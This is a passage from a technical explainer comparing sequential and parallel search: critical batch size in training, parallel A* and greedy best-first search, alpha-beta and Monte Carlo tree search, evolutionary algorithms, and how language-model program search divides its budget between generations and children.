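Here S is the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance and E is the total number of examples. S_min and E_min are the smallest values that each could have with any batch size. The *critical batch size* is E_min/S_min. For example, if S_min is 10,000 steps and E_min is 10 million examples, the critical batch size is 1,000:

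| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples, so S/S_min and E/E_min both equal 2 and the formula gives (2 − 1)(2 − 1) = 1. A batch ten times the critical size uses 5.5 times as many examples and saves less than half the steps.

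The formula comes from a simple model of noise. A batch of B examples gives an estimate of the best change, with variance proportional to 1/B. Let b be the batch size at which this noise is about as large as the signal. Under the paper's approximations, the best possible progress in one step is 1/(1 + b/B) of what a perfect estimate would allow. The number of steps, S, is then S_min(1 + b/B). Multiplying by B gives the number of examples, E = S_min(B + b), which approaches a minimum of E_min = S_min·b as B shrinks. So S/S_min − 1 equals b/B, E/E_min − 1 equals B/b, and their product is 1. When B is larger than b, two batches would give nearly the same estimate, so combining them adds little.

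McCandlish and colleagues measured the noise on eight tasks, including image recognition and the video game Dota 2, and found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Later measurements on language models have considerably revised this finding.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, took saved copies of two language models from various points in training and continued training them with different batch sizes. They looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss for the same amount of text. This batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 17 million *tokens* (words or parts of words). The noise measurement underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. That measurement assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam,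 which adjusts the step size separately for each number in the network. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice, the researchers trained the smaller model with 43% fewer steps and a slightly lower loss.

The critical batch size also depends on the amount of data. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2018 formula still fits reasonably well, except at very small batch sizes. It also found that the critical size grows roughly as the 0.46 power of the data, regardless of model size. A hundred times as much data therefore allows batches about eight times larger, but raises the minimum number of steps about twelvefold.

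The number of rounds also depends on the training method. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer method, trains efficiently at much larger batch sizes than AdamW, a common version of Adam. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own attempts, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that larger batches reduced the number of updates without requiring more attempts, but this no longer held at 2,048 and 4,096 prompts per batch.

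Researchers disagree about the 2018 formula's implication that the smallest batches use data best. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, finds that with AdamW the best batch size grows as about the 0.57 power of the amount of data. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, constant during training. They found that small batches needed less data than larger ones to reach a moderate loss, but more to reach a low one.

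These results may partly reflect settings that suit large batches. Zhou and colleagues measured these curves using the same learning rate for every batch size, and a rate that works for a large batch can be too high for a small, noisy one. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that, with suitable settings, even a batch size of one does as well as larger batches or better. When Bergsma and colleagues tuned one setting for each batch size, one model's loss was 2.579 with batches of 63 text sequences and 2.563 with batches of 252, a difference of less than 1%.

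The proof that the best sequential search never needs more work than parallel search holds even if larger batches use data better under some training methods. A single processor can imitate a large batch by adding up the recommended changes before it adjusts the network, which is called *gradient accumulation*. If adjusting the network after every example gives a worse result, the cause is how the training method uses the feedback.

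## Best-first search, game trees and Monte Carlo tree search

A route planner and a chess program both search through sequences of actions. Each action leads from one *state*, such as a town or a chess position, to another. *Expanding* a state means listing the states that one action can reach from it. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the program must choose which states to expand. It can use the results of earlier expansions to make that choice.

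### A* and the states it cannot skip

*Best-first search* keeps an *open list* of the states it has reached but not yet expanded. At each step, it expands the most promising state on the list and adds any new states it finds. It stops when the most promising state is the goal.

A* is a best-first search for the lowest-cost route. It first expands the state with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to that state, and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. Suppose a driver wants the shortest route to a port. Town X is 30 km from the start by road and 10 km from the port in a straight line, so its g + h is 40. Town Y is 5 km from the start and 20 km from the port, so its g + h is 25. A* expands Y first, because a route through Y could be as short as 25 km.

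A straight line is never longer than a road, so these estimates are never too high. They are also *consistent*, meaning that driving along a road never reduces the estimate by more than the road's length. With such estimates, A* always finds a shortest route. Any other method with the same guarantee must expand every town whose priority is below the length of that route, if it can learn about a town's roads only by expanding the town:

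1. Suppose the shortest route is 50 km long, and a rival method announces it without expanding Y.
2. The rival has not seen the roads that leave Y. One of them could be a straight road to the port, 20 km long. The estimates would still be consistent and never too high, and everything the rival has seen would be the same.
3. On that map, the shortest route is 25 km long, but the rival would still announce the 50 km route.
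4. A method that is always right must therefore expand Y, and by the same reasoning every other town with a priority below 50.

Shimoda and Fukunaga (2025), in *Parallel Greedy Best-First Search with a Bound on the Number of Expansions*, point out that this rule also applies to parallel versions of A*. Extra processors can therefore do work that the search has to do anyway.

A shared open list limits the work that parallel A* wastes. Suppose p processors work in rounds, expanding the p best states on the list in each round. Until they find the shortest route, the best state on the list has a priority no higher than that route's length, so a sequential A* with bad luck in breaking ties would expand it too. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of expansions in that sequential search, and the total work is at most p times as much. In practice, the list often contains many states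 that A* must expand, so most of the p choices are useful. Some work is wasted when the list is short, or when a processor expands a state before another one finds a shorter way to reach it.

A shared list can become a bottleneck if many processors need it at once. Yang, Aasawat and Yoshizoe (2020), in *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design*, describe a common solution in which a formula assigns each state to a processor more or less at random. This spreads the work evenly but requires a message between processors at almost every step. They report that it has been efficient for A* in experiments.

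### Why greedy search can go wrong in parallel

*Greedy best-first search* uses h alone as the priority and ignores the distance travelled. It would expand town X first, because X is closer to the port. It may not find the shortest route, but it often needs far fewer expansions than A*, so many automated planning programs use it.

Greedy search has no set of states that it must expand. If a spare processor expands the second-best state on the list, it may find a state that has a very low estimated distance to the goal but leads into a large dead end. A sequential search might never have found that state. All the processors will then turn to the dead end, because its states have lower estimates than those on the way to the goal.

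In the simplest parallel version, every *thread* (one of several streams of instructions that a computer runs at once) takes the best state from a shared list. Kuroiwa and Fukunaga proved in 2020 that for any number N, there is a problem on which this search expands more than N times as many states as the sequential search. According to Shimoda and Fukunaga, Kuroiwa and Fukunaga had earlier found slowdowns of orders of magnitude on some standard planning problems.

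Kuroiwa and Fukunaga also proposed PUHF, which expands only states that a sequential greedy search could expand under some way of breaking ties. Shimoda and Fukunaga show that this restriction does not limit the extra work either. Their example resembles a building with three long corridors of x rooms, each leading to the goal. One front door opens onto the first corridor. The other opens onto a hall with two more doors, which lead to the second and third corridors. Rooms inside a corridor look better than the doors the search has passed, so a sequential search follows whichever corridor it enters to the goal, expanding about x states.

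Two threads can go through both front doors at once. They explore the first corridor, but its last room looks no better than the two doors in the hall, so they may try those two doors next, again together. They then explore the other two corridors before reaching the goal, expanding about 3x states in total. Each of these states is on some sequential search's path, but no single sequential search would visit them all.

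Shimoda and Fukunaga then nest t such structures inside one another. A sequential search expands at most about x + t states, while PUHF may expand more than x·t. If x is 1,000 and t is 100, the sequential search expands at most about 1,100 states, while PUHF may expand more than 100,000.

Their remedy is One Bench At a Time (OBAT). A *bench* is a region, like one of these corridors, that a greedy search has to leave through an exit before it can explore another. A state may be the entrance to a new bench if one of its successors has a lower estimate than its own. OBAT lets threads expand several such states at once, but it holds the results and releases them one state at a time. In the building, two threads may look behind both front doors, but OBAT adds only one door's rooms to the open list, so both threads work along the same corridor.

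OBAT expands at most N + kL states, where k is the number of threads, L is the number of states on the route it finds, and N is the number of states that a sequential greedy search expands with some way of breaking ties. The proof has two parts:

1. OBAT releases results in an order that some sequential greedy search could follow, so it completes at most N expansions.
2. The only other expansions are those still on hold at the end. At most k of them can share the same estimate, and they can have at most L different estimates between them.

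For sixteen threads and a route of 100 states, the extra work is at most 1,600 expansions. But N refers to a sequential search that may break ties unluckily, and one with luckier tie-breaking might need far fewer expansions.

Shimoda and Fukunaga tested the methods on 1,260 planning problems, with a limit of five minutes for each:

| Method | Threads | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential greedy search | 1 | 401 |
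| Simple shared list | 16 | 529 |
| PUHF3, a later version of PUHF | 16 | 494 |
| OBAT | 16 | 496 |
| OBAT with separate evaluation | 16 | 532 |

OBAT expanded considerably fewer states than the simple method, but solved fewer problems because its threads often had to wait for permission to continue. Separate evaluation lets waiting threads calculate the estimates for states that another thread has found. It also raised the simple method's total to 532, so the guarantee did not reduce the number of problems solved overall. Sixteen threads solved only a third more problems than one thread, although they could do up to sixteen times as much work in the same five minutes.

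### Alpha-beta pruning

A chess program must allow for an opponent who wants the opposite result. If each position has 30 legal moves and the program looks six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. In the basic method, *minimax*, the program scores all of them and works backwards, assuming that White always chooses the move with the highest value and Black the one with the lowest.

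*Alpha-beta pruning* gives the same answer while examining fewer positions. Suppose White has found that one move leads to an even game. The program then examines a second move and finds that Black's first reply wins a knight. White will not play the second move, whatever Black's other 29 replies lead to, so the program can skip them. The result for the first move is a *bound* that the second has to beat.

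The saving is largest if the program always examines the best move first. To establish the value of the starting position, it must prove two things:

- White can get at least this much. The proof needs only one move at each of White's turns, but all 30 replies at each of Black's, which makes 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 final positions.
- Black can stop White from getting more. This proof needs all 30 of White's moves at each turn and only one reply to each, which makes another 27,000.

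The two sets share one position, the one reached when both players make their best moves, so the total is 53,999, or less than one position in 13,000. In a game where any combination of scores is possible, no method that uses only the scores of final positions can examine fewer. If moves are examined in the worst order, alpha-beta may skip no positions, so chess programs use the results of shallower searches to decide which moves to examine first.

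Modern programs also skip moves that merely look poor, at some risk of missing a good one. The *branching factor* of a search is the number of moves per position that would produce a tree of the same size and depth. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the open-source chess program Stockfish, reports that Stockfish 17 searched the starting position to a nominal depth of 30 by examining 6.3 million positions, which gives a branching factor of about 1.7.

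If several processors examine White's moves at the same time, they begin before any bound exists. With perfect ordering, the program needs 27,899 final positions to find the exact value of the best move. Once it has that bound, it can reject each of the other 29 moves with just 900 positions. Without the bound, every move costs 27,899:

| Plan | Positions scored | Time, if scoring one position takes one step |
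|---|---|---|
| One processor | 53,999 | 53,999 steps |
| 30 processors, all moves at once | 836,970 | 27,899 steps |
| One processor on the best move, then 29 on the others | 53,999 | 28,799 steps |

The last plan is nearly as fast as examining all moves at once and does less than a fifteenth of the work. Processors can speed it up further by dividing the work on the best move in the same way. Real programs can only estimate which move is best, so the bound they wait for may be weak, and a later search may find a better move.

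Stockfish uses Lazy SMP, in which every thread searches from the current position and all threads share a table of results, so each can skip positions that another has settled. The project's testers measured the search overhead by letting the parallel program examine more positions until it played as well as the sequential one. With 64 threads, it needed about twice as many positions in games where the sequential program could examine 240 million positions plus 2.4 million per move. The overhead was larger in shorter games. The testers extrapolate that more than 300 threads could be at least 80% efficient in the longest computer tournaments, but did not test this directly.

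An older Stockfish test gave both sides the same total processor time. Eight threads with ten seconds per game, plus a tenth of a second per move, played one thread with eight times as long. The eight threads scored 40.6%, which puts them 66 Elo points lower. (A player 100 points stronger should score about 64%.) In longer, one-minute games, using eight threads instead of one gained 179 points, while giving a single thread eight times as long gained 218.

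### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta needs a reasonably accurate way to score positions in the middle of a game. Programmers long struggled to write one for the board game Go. *Monte Carlo tree search* can instead estimate a position's value by playing games from it to the end. It repeats four steps:

1. *Selection:* starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree it has built so far, until it reaches a position with untried moves.
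2. *Expansion:* it adds one of the new positions to the tree.
3. *Simulation:* it plays a quick game from there, often with random moves, and notes the result.
4. *Backpropagation:* it adds this result to the record of every position it passed through.

When the budget runs out, the program usually plays the move it has simulated most often. Programs such as AlphaZero replace the quick game with a neural network's estimate and train that network on the results of the search.

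The selection step resembles the choice among slot machines. The program should spend most simulations on moves that have done well, but a move with a poor record after five tries may just have been unlucky. A common rule, called UCT, chooses the move with the highest value of

V + β√(2 ln N / n).

Here V is the move's average result, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of times it has visited the current position, and β controls how strongly the rule favours moves with few tries. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and β is 0.5. After 100 simulations, the records might be:

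| Move | Wins | Tries | Average | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 75 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

The next simulation tries C. If it wins, C's score rises to 0.95, and the simulation after that also tries C. If it loses, the score falls to 0.79 and B is next. Each choice can thus depend on the previous result. Any other processor that starts before this simulation finishes has to choose without its result, and if it simply applies the rule, it will choose C as well.

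### Parallel forms of Monte Carlo tree search

Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik, in *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, compared three ways to divide the work:

- In *leaf parallelisation*, all processors play simulations from the same new position. This gives a more accurate value for that position, but no information about others.
- In *root parallelisation*, each processor builds a separate tree, and the program combines their records at the end. With sixteen processors and 128 simulations, each tree gets only eight.
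- In *tree parallelisation*, all processors work on one shared tree, and each can use any result that another has finished.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that independent trees can explore more of the game than one tree does. But *A New Method for Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Mirsoleimani, Plaat and colleagues, 2016) describes a Go experiment in which a program with a shared tree and four to eight threads beat the same program with separate trees on 64 processor cores.

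Chaslot and colleagues found that a shared tree works well only with a *virtual loss*. When a processor starts a simulation, the program temporarily records it as a loss, so that other processors tend to choose different moves. In the example, C's score falls from 0.88 to 0.79 when the first processor starts, so the second processor tries B.

A virtual loss can also drive processors away from a good move. If sixteen of them were all simulating A, its average would appear to fall from 0.60 to 0.49, even though none of those simulations had ended in a loss. In another version, the program subtracts a fixed amount from the move's value, and this penalty does not shrink even after thousands of good results.

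Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Watch the Unobserved*, proposed a gentler correction, WU-UCT. It adds unfinished simulations to the number of tries but leaves the average result alone:

V + β√(2 ln(N + O) / (n + o)),

where O and o are the numbers of unfinished simulations from the current position and through the move. If one processor is simulating C, the move's score falls to 0.82, which is still enough to send the next processor to B. When a move already has thousands of tries, sixteen more hardly change its score, so many processors can explore it together.

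The researchers compared these methods on fifteen Atari video games, with ten runs per game. Every method used 128 simulations per decision, so the budgets matched. The parallel methods had sixteen processors, and sequential UCT took about sixteen times as long as WU-UCT. Average scores in four of the games were:

| Game | Sequential | WU-UCT | Shared tree with virtual loss | Separate trees | Same leaf |
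|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 23,021 | 19,804 | 14,000 | 7,156 | 5,378 |
| Road Runner | 52,300 | 46,720 | 24,680 | 38,300 | 25,452 |
| Space Invaders | 3,535 | 3,393 | 2,651 | 2,543 | 2,435 |
| Centipede | 652,810 | 1,163,034 | 439,433 | 184,265 | 162,333 |

Sequential search scored higher on average than WU-UCT in nine of the fifteen games, lower in four, and the same in two. WU-UCT's large lead in Centipede may be luck, since its score there had a standard deviation of about 404,000. Leaf parallelisation did worse than sequential search in all fifteen games. The methods that let processors use one another's results most effectively generally lost the least performance relative to sequential search.

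### More simulations or stronger play

Adding processors can increase the number of simulations per second without improving play as much. Mirsoleimani and colleagues therefore separate *playout speedup*, which measures how much faster the program completes its simulations, from *strength speedup*, which also depends on how well it plays. A program with sixteen processors has a perfect playout speedup if it completes as many simulations as the sequential program in a sixteenth of the time, and a perfect strength speedup only if it also plays as well.

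Communication between processors also slows parallel search. Yang and colleagues describe experiments in which Richard Segal emulated a machine whose threads could communicate without overhead. The Go program kept getting faster up to 512 threads, but on real networked machines it gained little beyond 32 cores. Most of the difficulty at that scale therefore came from moving information between machines, rather than from choosing moves before earlier results were in.

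Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured the cost of missing results in a chess program similar to AlphaZero. The program used a virtual penalty to keep several positions from one tree awaiting evaluation at once, while the network and the number of simulations per move stayed the same. With 1,000 simulations, the results against Stockfish were:

| Positions evaluated at once | Elo | Time for the match |
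|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,823 | about 18 minutes |
| 4 | 2,804 | about 3.6 minutes |
| 16 | 2,778 | about 1.5 minutes |

The 45-point drop is within the experiment's margin of error. In another test, Braun found that doubling the number of simulations added about 81 points. If the true drop is no more than 45 points, sixteen-way parallelism weakened the program by at most roughly what it would gain from one and a half times as many simulations. The parallelism also made the match about twelve times faster.

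With only 100 simulations, evaluating sixteen positions at once made the program about 235 points weaker. That is half of the roughly 470 points it gained by going from 100 sequential simulations to 1,000. A search of 100 simulations in groups of sixteen has only about six rounds of feedback. A longer search would visit many of the same positions anyway, so choosing them too early matters less.

*On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) supports this explanation mathematically. Its measure is *regret*, the total amount by which a program's simulations fall short of always following the best moves. For trees two levels deep, the regret of sequential UCT grows in proportion to ln n, where n is the number of simulations. With M processors, WU-UCT's regret grows no faster than ln n + M/√(ln n). The extra term shrinks towards zero, but going from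 a thousand simulations to a million reduces it by only about 30%.

A less efficient search can be the better choice if the hardware runs it much faster. In *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cazenave, 2021), a graphics processor evaluated 38 Go positions per second when it processed them one at a time, and 995 per second in batches of 32. Cazenave first played a batched program with eight batches, or up to 256 evaluations, against a sequential program with 64 evaluations. Using a virtual loss, the batched program won only 13% to 21% of its games, even though it evaluated about three times as many positions.

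Cazenave then replaced the virtual loss with a *virtual mean*, which assumes that an unfinished evaluation will match the move's average so far. With this and several other improvements, a program using 32 batches of 32 evaluations won 68% of games against one using 512 sequential evaluations. At the measured speeds, the batches would take about one second and the sequential evaluations about thirteen. The batched program was faster and stronger, but it used up to twice as many evaluations, so it did not necessarily get more from each one.

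Yang and colleagues compared methods at equal total processor time on a different problem, designing molecules with a high score on a standard chemical benchmark. The parallel programs ran for ten minutes. The sequential program ran on one core for as long as it took to use the same number of core-minutes, which was almost 43 hours in the largest comparison. The averages over ten runs were:

| Core-minutes | Sequential | MP-MCTS | TDS-df-UCT | TDS-UCT |
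|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.97 | 6.82 | 7.26 | 5.83 |
| 160 | 8.54 | 8.01 | 8.14 | 6.24 |
| 640 | 9.23 | 9.03 | 8.59 | 7.47 |
| 2,560 | 11.17 | 11.46 | 8.22 | 7.39 |

All three parallel methods distribute a shared tree among the cores, but they pass on results differently. TDS-UCT sends every result back to the root, and the messages overload the core that holds it. TDS-df-UCT sends far fewer messages, but its cores often lack the better results that others have found, so they build a wide and shallow tree. MP-MCTS, which Yang and colleagues developed, also stores recent results throughout the tree, where other cores can find them sooner. Its results on 256 cores matched those of sequential search to within the variation between runs.

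A program with many decisions to make can avoid most of this tradeoff by running a separate search for each. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists this as an alternative to dividing a single search. Braun uses it in training, where the program plays many games against itself at once. Each batch can contain one position from each game, which keeps the graphics processor busy while the program still uses each result to choose the next simulation in that game's tree. When a person is waiting for its move in a single game, the program has only one tree to search and must choose between a faster answer and a better-informed search.

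## Evolutionary methods and program search with language models

An *evolutionary algorithm* makes random changes to a good candidate, scores the results and continues from the best of them, as the weasel program does. Each round is a *generation*. The (1+λ) evolutionary algorithm is a simple version for strings of n bits (zeros and ones):

1. Choose a random string as the parent.
2. Make λ copies of the parent, and flip each bit of each copy with probability 1/n. These copies are the children, and they differ from the parent in one place on average.
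3. Score the children. If the best one scores at least as well as the parent, it becomes the new parent.
4. Return to step 2.

Theorists often study this algorithm on two test problems. *OneMax* counts the ones in a string, so 1101 scores 3. *LeadingOnes* counts only the ones before the first zero, so 1101 scores 2. In both, the best string is all ones.

### When extra children waste work

Lehre and Sudholt (2019), in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, prove lower limits on the number of strings an algorithm must score. The limits cover every algorithm that makes each new string from a single earlier one and treats all positions, and both bit values, alike. With λ children per generation, the number of evaluations must grow at least in proportion to

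- λn/ln λ + n ln n for OneMax, and
- λn/ln(λ/n) + n² for LeadingOnes,

where any logarithm in a denominator counts as 1 if it is smaller than that. The terms n ln n and n² give the work that the search needs even with one child per generation. The terms that contain λ give the cost of large generations.

For OneMax, the two terms are equal when λ/ln λ = ln n, or roughly when λ = ln n · ln ln n. This gives a λ of about 13 for a 1,000-bit string and 36 for a million-bit string. For LeadingOnes, the extra evaluations from large generations dominate when λ exceeds n, which is 1,000 for a 1,000-bit string. These thresholds leave out constant factors, so the true values could be several times larger or smaller.

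The thresholds differ because improvements are common at the start of OneMax and rare throughout LeadingOnes. When i of the n bits in a OneMax string are wrong, a child has a chance of about i/(2.7n) of correcting one of them and changing nothing else. With 500 wrong bits out of 1,000, almost one child in five does this. A generation of 100 children contains about 18 such improvements, but only one child becomes the next parent, so the other improvements are lost.

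Producing more children per generation also improves the best child only a little. By much the same argument that limits best-of-N, the best of λ children corrects at most on the order of ln λ bits. Correcting about n/2 bits therefore takes at least about n/ln λ generations, or λn/ln λ evaluations. The n ln n term comes from the end of the search, when only a few wrong bits remain. Each bit flips in only one child in n, so it takes about n ln n children before every wrong bit has flipped at least once.

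In LeadingOnes, the score can rise only if the first zero flips, and each child has at most a 1/n chance of flipping it. On a 1,000-bit string, a sequential search makes between 1,000 and 2,700 tries per improvement. Nearly all of them fail, so a generation of 200 children consists mostly of failures that the sequential search would have made anyway. Parallel search wastes much of its work only when the generation size λ is larger than n, because several children then often correct the same bit.

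LeadingOnes still needs many rounds because each improvement depends on the one before, but it also needs far more tries than OneMax. With one child per generation, the algorithm takes about 860,000 tries on average to solve LeadingOnes with 1,000 bits, and fewer than 20,000 to solve OneMax. The LeadingOnes tries can be spread over about 1,000 rounds with hundreds of children each.

Lehre and Sudholt also show that an algorithm can reach the OneMax limit by flipping more bits while it is far from the goal. With 1,000 bits, 1,000 children and half the bits wrong, their formula flips about four bits per child. A lucky child can then gain more, so large generations waste less.

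The limits do not apply to a search that can choose which positions to change. A single batch of 1,001 strings solves OneMax with 1,000 bits, in the same way that 729 lines reveal the weasel's target. For LeadingOnes, *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) reports that the best unrestricted search needs on the order of n log log n evaluations, far fewer than n². In both problems, therefore, many of the evaluations are needed only because the changes are blind.

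The threshold is lower when parallel searches share results with fewer others. In an *island model*, separate searches each create one child per round and pass on what they have found. Doerr gives bounds for a class of problems that includes LeadingOnes. If every island shares its results with all the others, about n islands can run in parallel before the total work rises substantially. If islands share only with their neighbours, the threshold is about n^(2/3) in a square grid and √n in a ring. For n = 1,000, the three thresholds are 1,000, 100 and 32 islands, again up to constant factors.

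### Language models that change programs

Random changes to the characters of a computer program usually break it. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used language models to propose the changes instead. The model reads a program, its score and perhaps some earlier attempts, and writes a new version. An evaluator then runs the new program and scores it.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system of this kind, to 67 mathematical problems. They tested the effect of parallelism on an inequality problem, where a better construction gives a better numerical bound. They averaged the results of 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10, and 10 with 20. The threads could build on one another's best constructions, but each made its own calls to the language model.

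The runs with 20 threads beat the best published bound much sooner than those with 2 threads, but needed more model calls in total. Doubling the threads roughly doubled the rate of calls but didn't halve the time needed to beat the bound. Georgiev and colleagues describe the results as noisy. They recommend many threads for quick exploration, and fewer threads over a longer period to keep costs down.

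Counting only model calls leaves out much of the computation in these runs. AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that are themselves search methods. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and it may try millions of candidates. Because the time is fixed, the compute used to run the programs grows in proportion to the number of model calls.

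### Dividing a budget between generations and children

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how dividing a fixed budget between generations and parallel versions affects the result. The method gives a language model the best program so far, asks for N new versions in parallel, and repeats this for T generations, so the budget is C = T·N calls. If T is 1, this is best-of-N, and if N is 1, every call can build on the previous result.

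They used three geometric tasks:

- *Circle packing:* fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.
- *MinMaxDist:* place 16 points so that the shortest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the longest.
- *Heilbronn triangle:* place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

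A score of 1 means the result matches a published record. The researchers tested budgets of 8 to 512 calls on four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and on Llama-3.1-8B, with ten runs for each division. For the same model and number of calls, the amount of arithmetic varied by less than 15% between divisions, so the budgets were closely matched.

The researchers summarised the average scores, V, with the formula

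ln(1 − V) = β₀ + a ln T + b ln N + c ln T ln N.

Here 1 − V is the remaining gap to the record. A negative a means that more generations reduce the gap, and a negative b means that more children do. A negative c means that each helps more when there is plenty of the other. For Qwen3-8B, the model with eight billion adjustable numbers, the fitted values are:

| Task | β₀ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
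| Circle packing | −0.020 | −0.602 | −0.496 | −0.027 |
| MinMaxDist | −0.590 | −0.208 | −0.290 | −0.106 |

With a budget of 128 calls, the formula gives these gaps:

| Generations | Children in each | Gap in circle packing | Gap in MinMaxDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.054 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.061 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.067 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 128 | 0.088 | 0.14 |

In circle packing, long searches do best, but it makes little difference whether a generation has one child or four. In MinMaxDist, a balance between the number of generations and the number of children per generation does best, and a single line of refinements does even worse than best-of-N. Doubling the number of generations in MinMaxDist removes only 13% of the gap with one child per generation, compared with 29% with 16 children.

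These values come from the fitted formula, and the measured advantage of the best division over best-of-N at 128 calls was larger, at 0.119 for circle packing and 0.102 for MinMaxDist. Part of that difference may arise because picking the highest of several noisy averages exaggerates the advantage. The formula fits MinMaxDist better than circle packing, where c is too close to zero to distinguish from noise. Xing and colleagues present the formula as a description of their data and do not claim that it predicts other tasks.

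With 512 calls, the measured average scores were:

| Model | Task | Best-of-512 | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Circle packing | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | MinMaxDist | 0.944 | 0.960 |
| Qwen3-8B | Heilbronn triangle | 0.339 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-14B | Circle packing | 0.926 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-14B | MinMaxDist | 0.867 | 0.981 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Circle packing | 0.843 | 0.843 |

Picking the best division can produce an apparent advantage by chance, so the researchers shuffled the scores among the divisions many times and checked how often an advantage at least as large appeared. In this table, only Qwen3-8B's result on the Heilbronn triangle and Qwen3-14B's on MinMaxDist were clearly distinguishable from chance. Feedback therefore helped most where a capable model still had room to improve on best-of-N, and little room remained when 512 independent attempts already came close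 to the record.

### How a search gets stuck

Xing and colleagues read the programs from runs with 512 generations of one child each to find out why some runs stopped improving. In circle packing, the model wrote two kinds of program. Some placed equal circles in rows and never scored above about 0.89. Others started from such a layout, then used a numerical optimiser from SciPy, a standard software library, to adjust the positions and sizes, and reached about 1.

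In one run, the optimiser first appeared in generation 13, and the score reached 0.998 by generation 24. In another, the model tried rows of circles for 437 generations without scoring above 0.82. The optimiser appeared in generation 438, and the score jumped to 0.98.

In MinMaxDist, programs that called an optimiser tended to settle on poor arrangements. Six of the ten runs ended with such a program and scored between 0.58 and 0.95, while the best simple approach, putting 5 points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one, scores 0.96 without optimisation. One of the six reached 0.67 in generation 8 and found nothing better in the remaining 504 generations. A working two-circle program would have replaced its parent at once, so the model cannot have written one in those attempts. It kept producing variations on the program in its prompt.

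The researchers suggest that the best division depends on how often the model proposes the right kind of program. If it rarely does, a wide generation makes it more likely that at least one child is of that kind before the run settles on another kind. Later generations can then refine that child. The researchers base this explanation on individual runs and did not measure how often the model proposes each kind of program.

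### Choosing which run to continue

Since identical settings can produce very different runs, Xing and colleagues also tried dividing the budget among several runs. Their method, BaSE, starts ten runs. After each call, a bandit rule uses the scores so far to choose which run gets the next call. One of the three rules they tested, UCB, is the basis of the UCT rule in tree search. Another, Thompson sampling, picks each run about as often as it is likely to be the best.

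For Qwen3-8B on the Heilbronn triangle, with 512 calls in total, the average scores were:

| Method | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Ten runs, next one chosen at random | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Ten runs, UCB | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Ten runs, Thompson sampling | 0.87 | 0.17 |

The bandit rules have the highest averages, but their standard errors are too large to establish an advantage over random choice. On MinMaxDist, random choice among ten runs needed 30% as much computation as a single run to reach a score of 0.95 reliably, and UCB needed 18%. Most of the saving therefore came from having ten separate starts, and a smaller part came from using feedback to choose which run to continue.

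Over eight combinations of model and task, BaSE scored 12.3% higher on average than the strongest of three existing program-search systems. But it did not always help. With four children per generation, for example, giving the whole budget to a single Qwen3-8B run worked better on both MinMaxDist and the Heilbronn triangle. Splitting the budget among too many runs also hurt, because 50 runs would get only about ten calls each.

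### Loss of diversity

In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) compared sequential and parallel search using the same number of tokens for each. They built twelve *harnesses* (programs that decide what a language model sees before each attempt) by combining four ways of asking for an improvement with three ways of choosing which earlier attempts to show it. In the parallel method, the model received the same starting solution every time and never saw the results of other attempts.

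The five tasks were circle packing, scheduling computer jobs, moving data cheaply between cloud providers, finding a short route through 100 cities, and writing a prompt for mathematics questions. Several sequential harnesses beat the parallel method on each task, but which ones did so varied by task. Most harnesses beat it on the route problem, but fewer than half did on circle packing. Xing and colleagues had found that circle packing favoured many generations, but they used different models and prompts, so the task alone does not determine which method is better.

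Sakarvadia and colleagues measured diversity by using a model to convert each solution into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and calculating how much the lists differed on average. Diversity fell as the sequential searches went on, and was generally lower than in the parallel searches. The researchers call this *mode collapse* and suspect that earlier solutions in the prompt lead the model to produce similar ones, as in Xing and colleagues' stuck runs.

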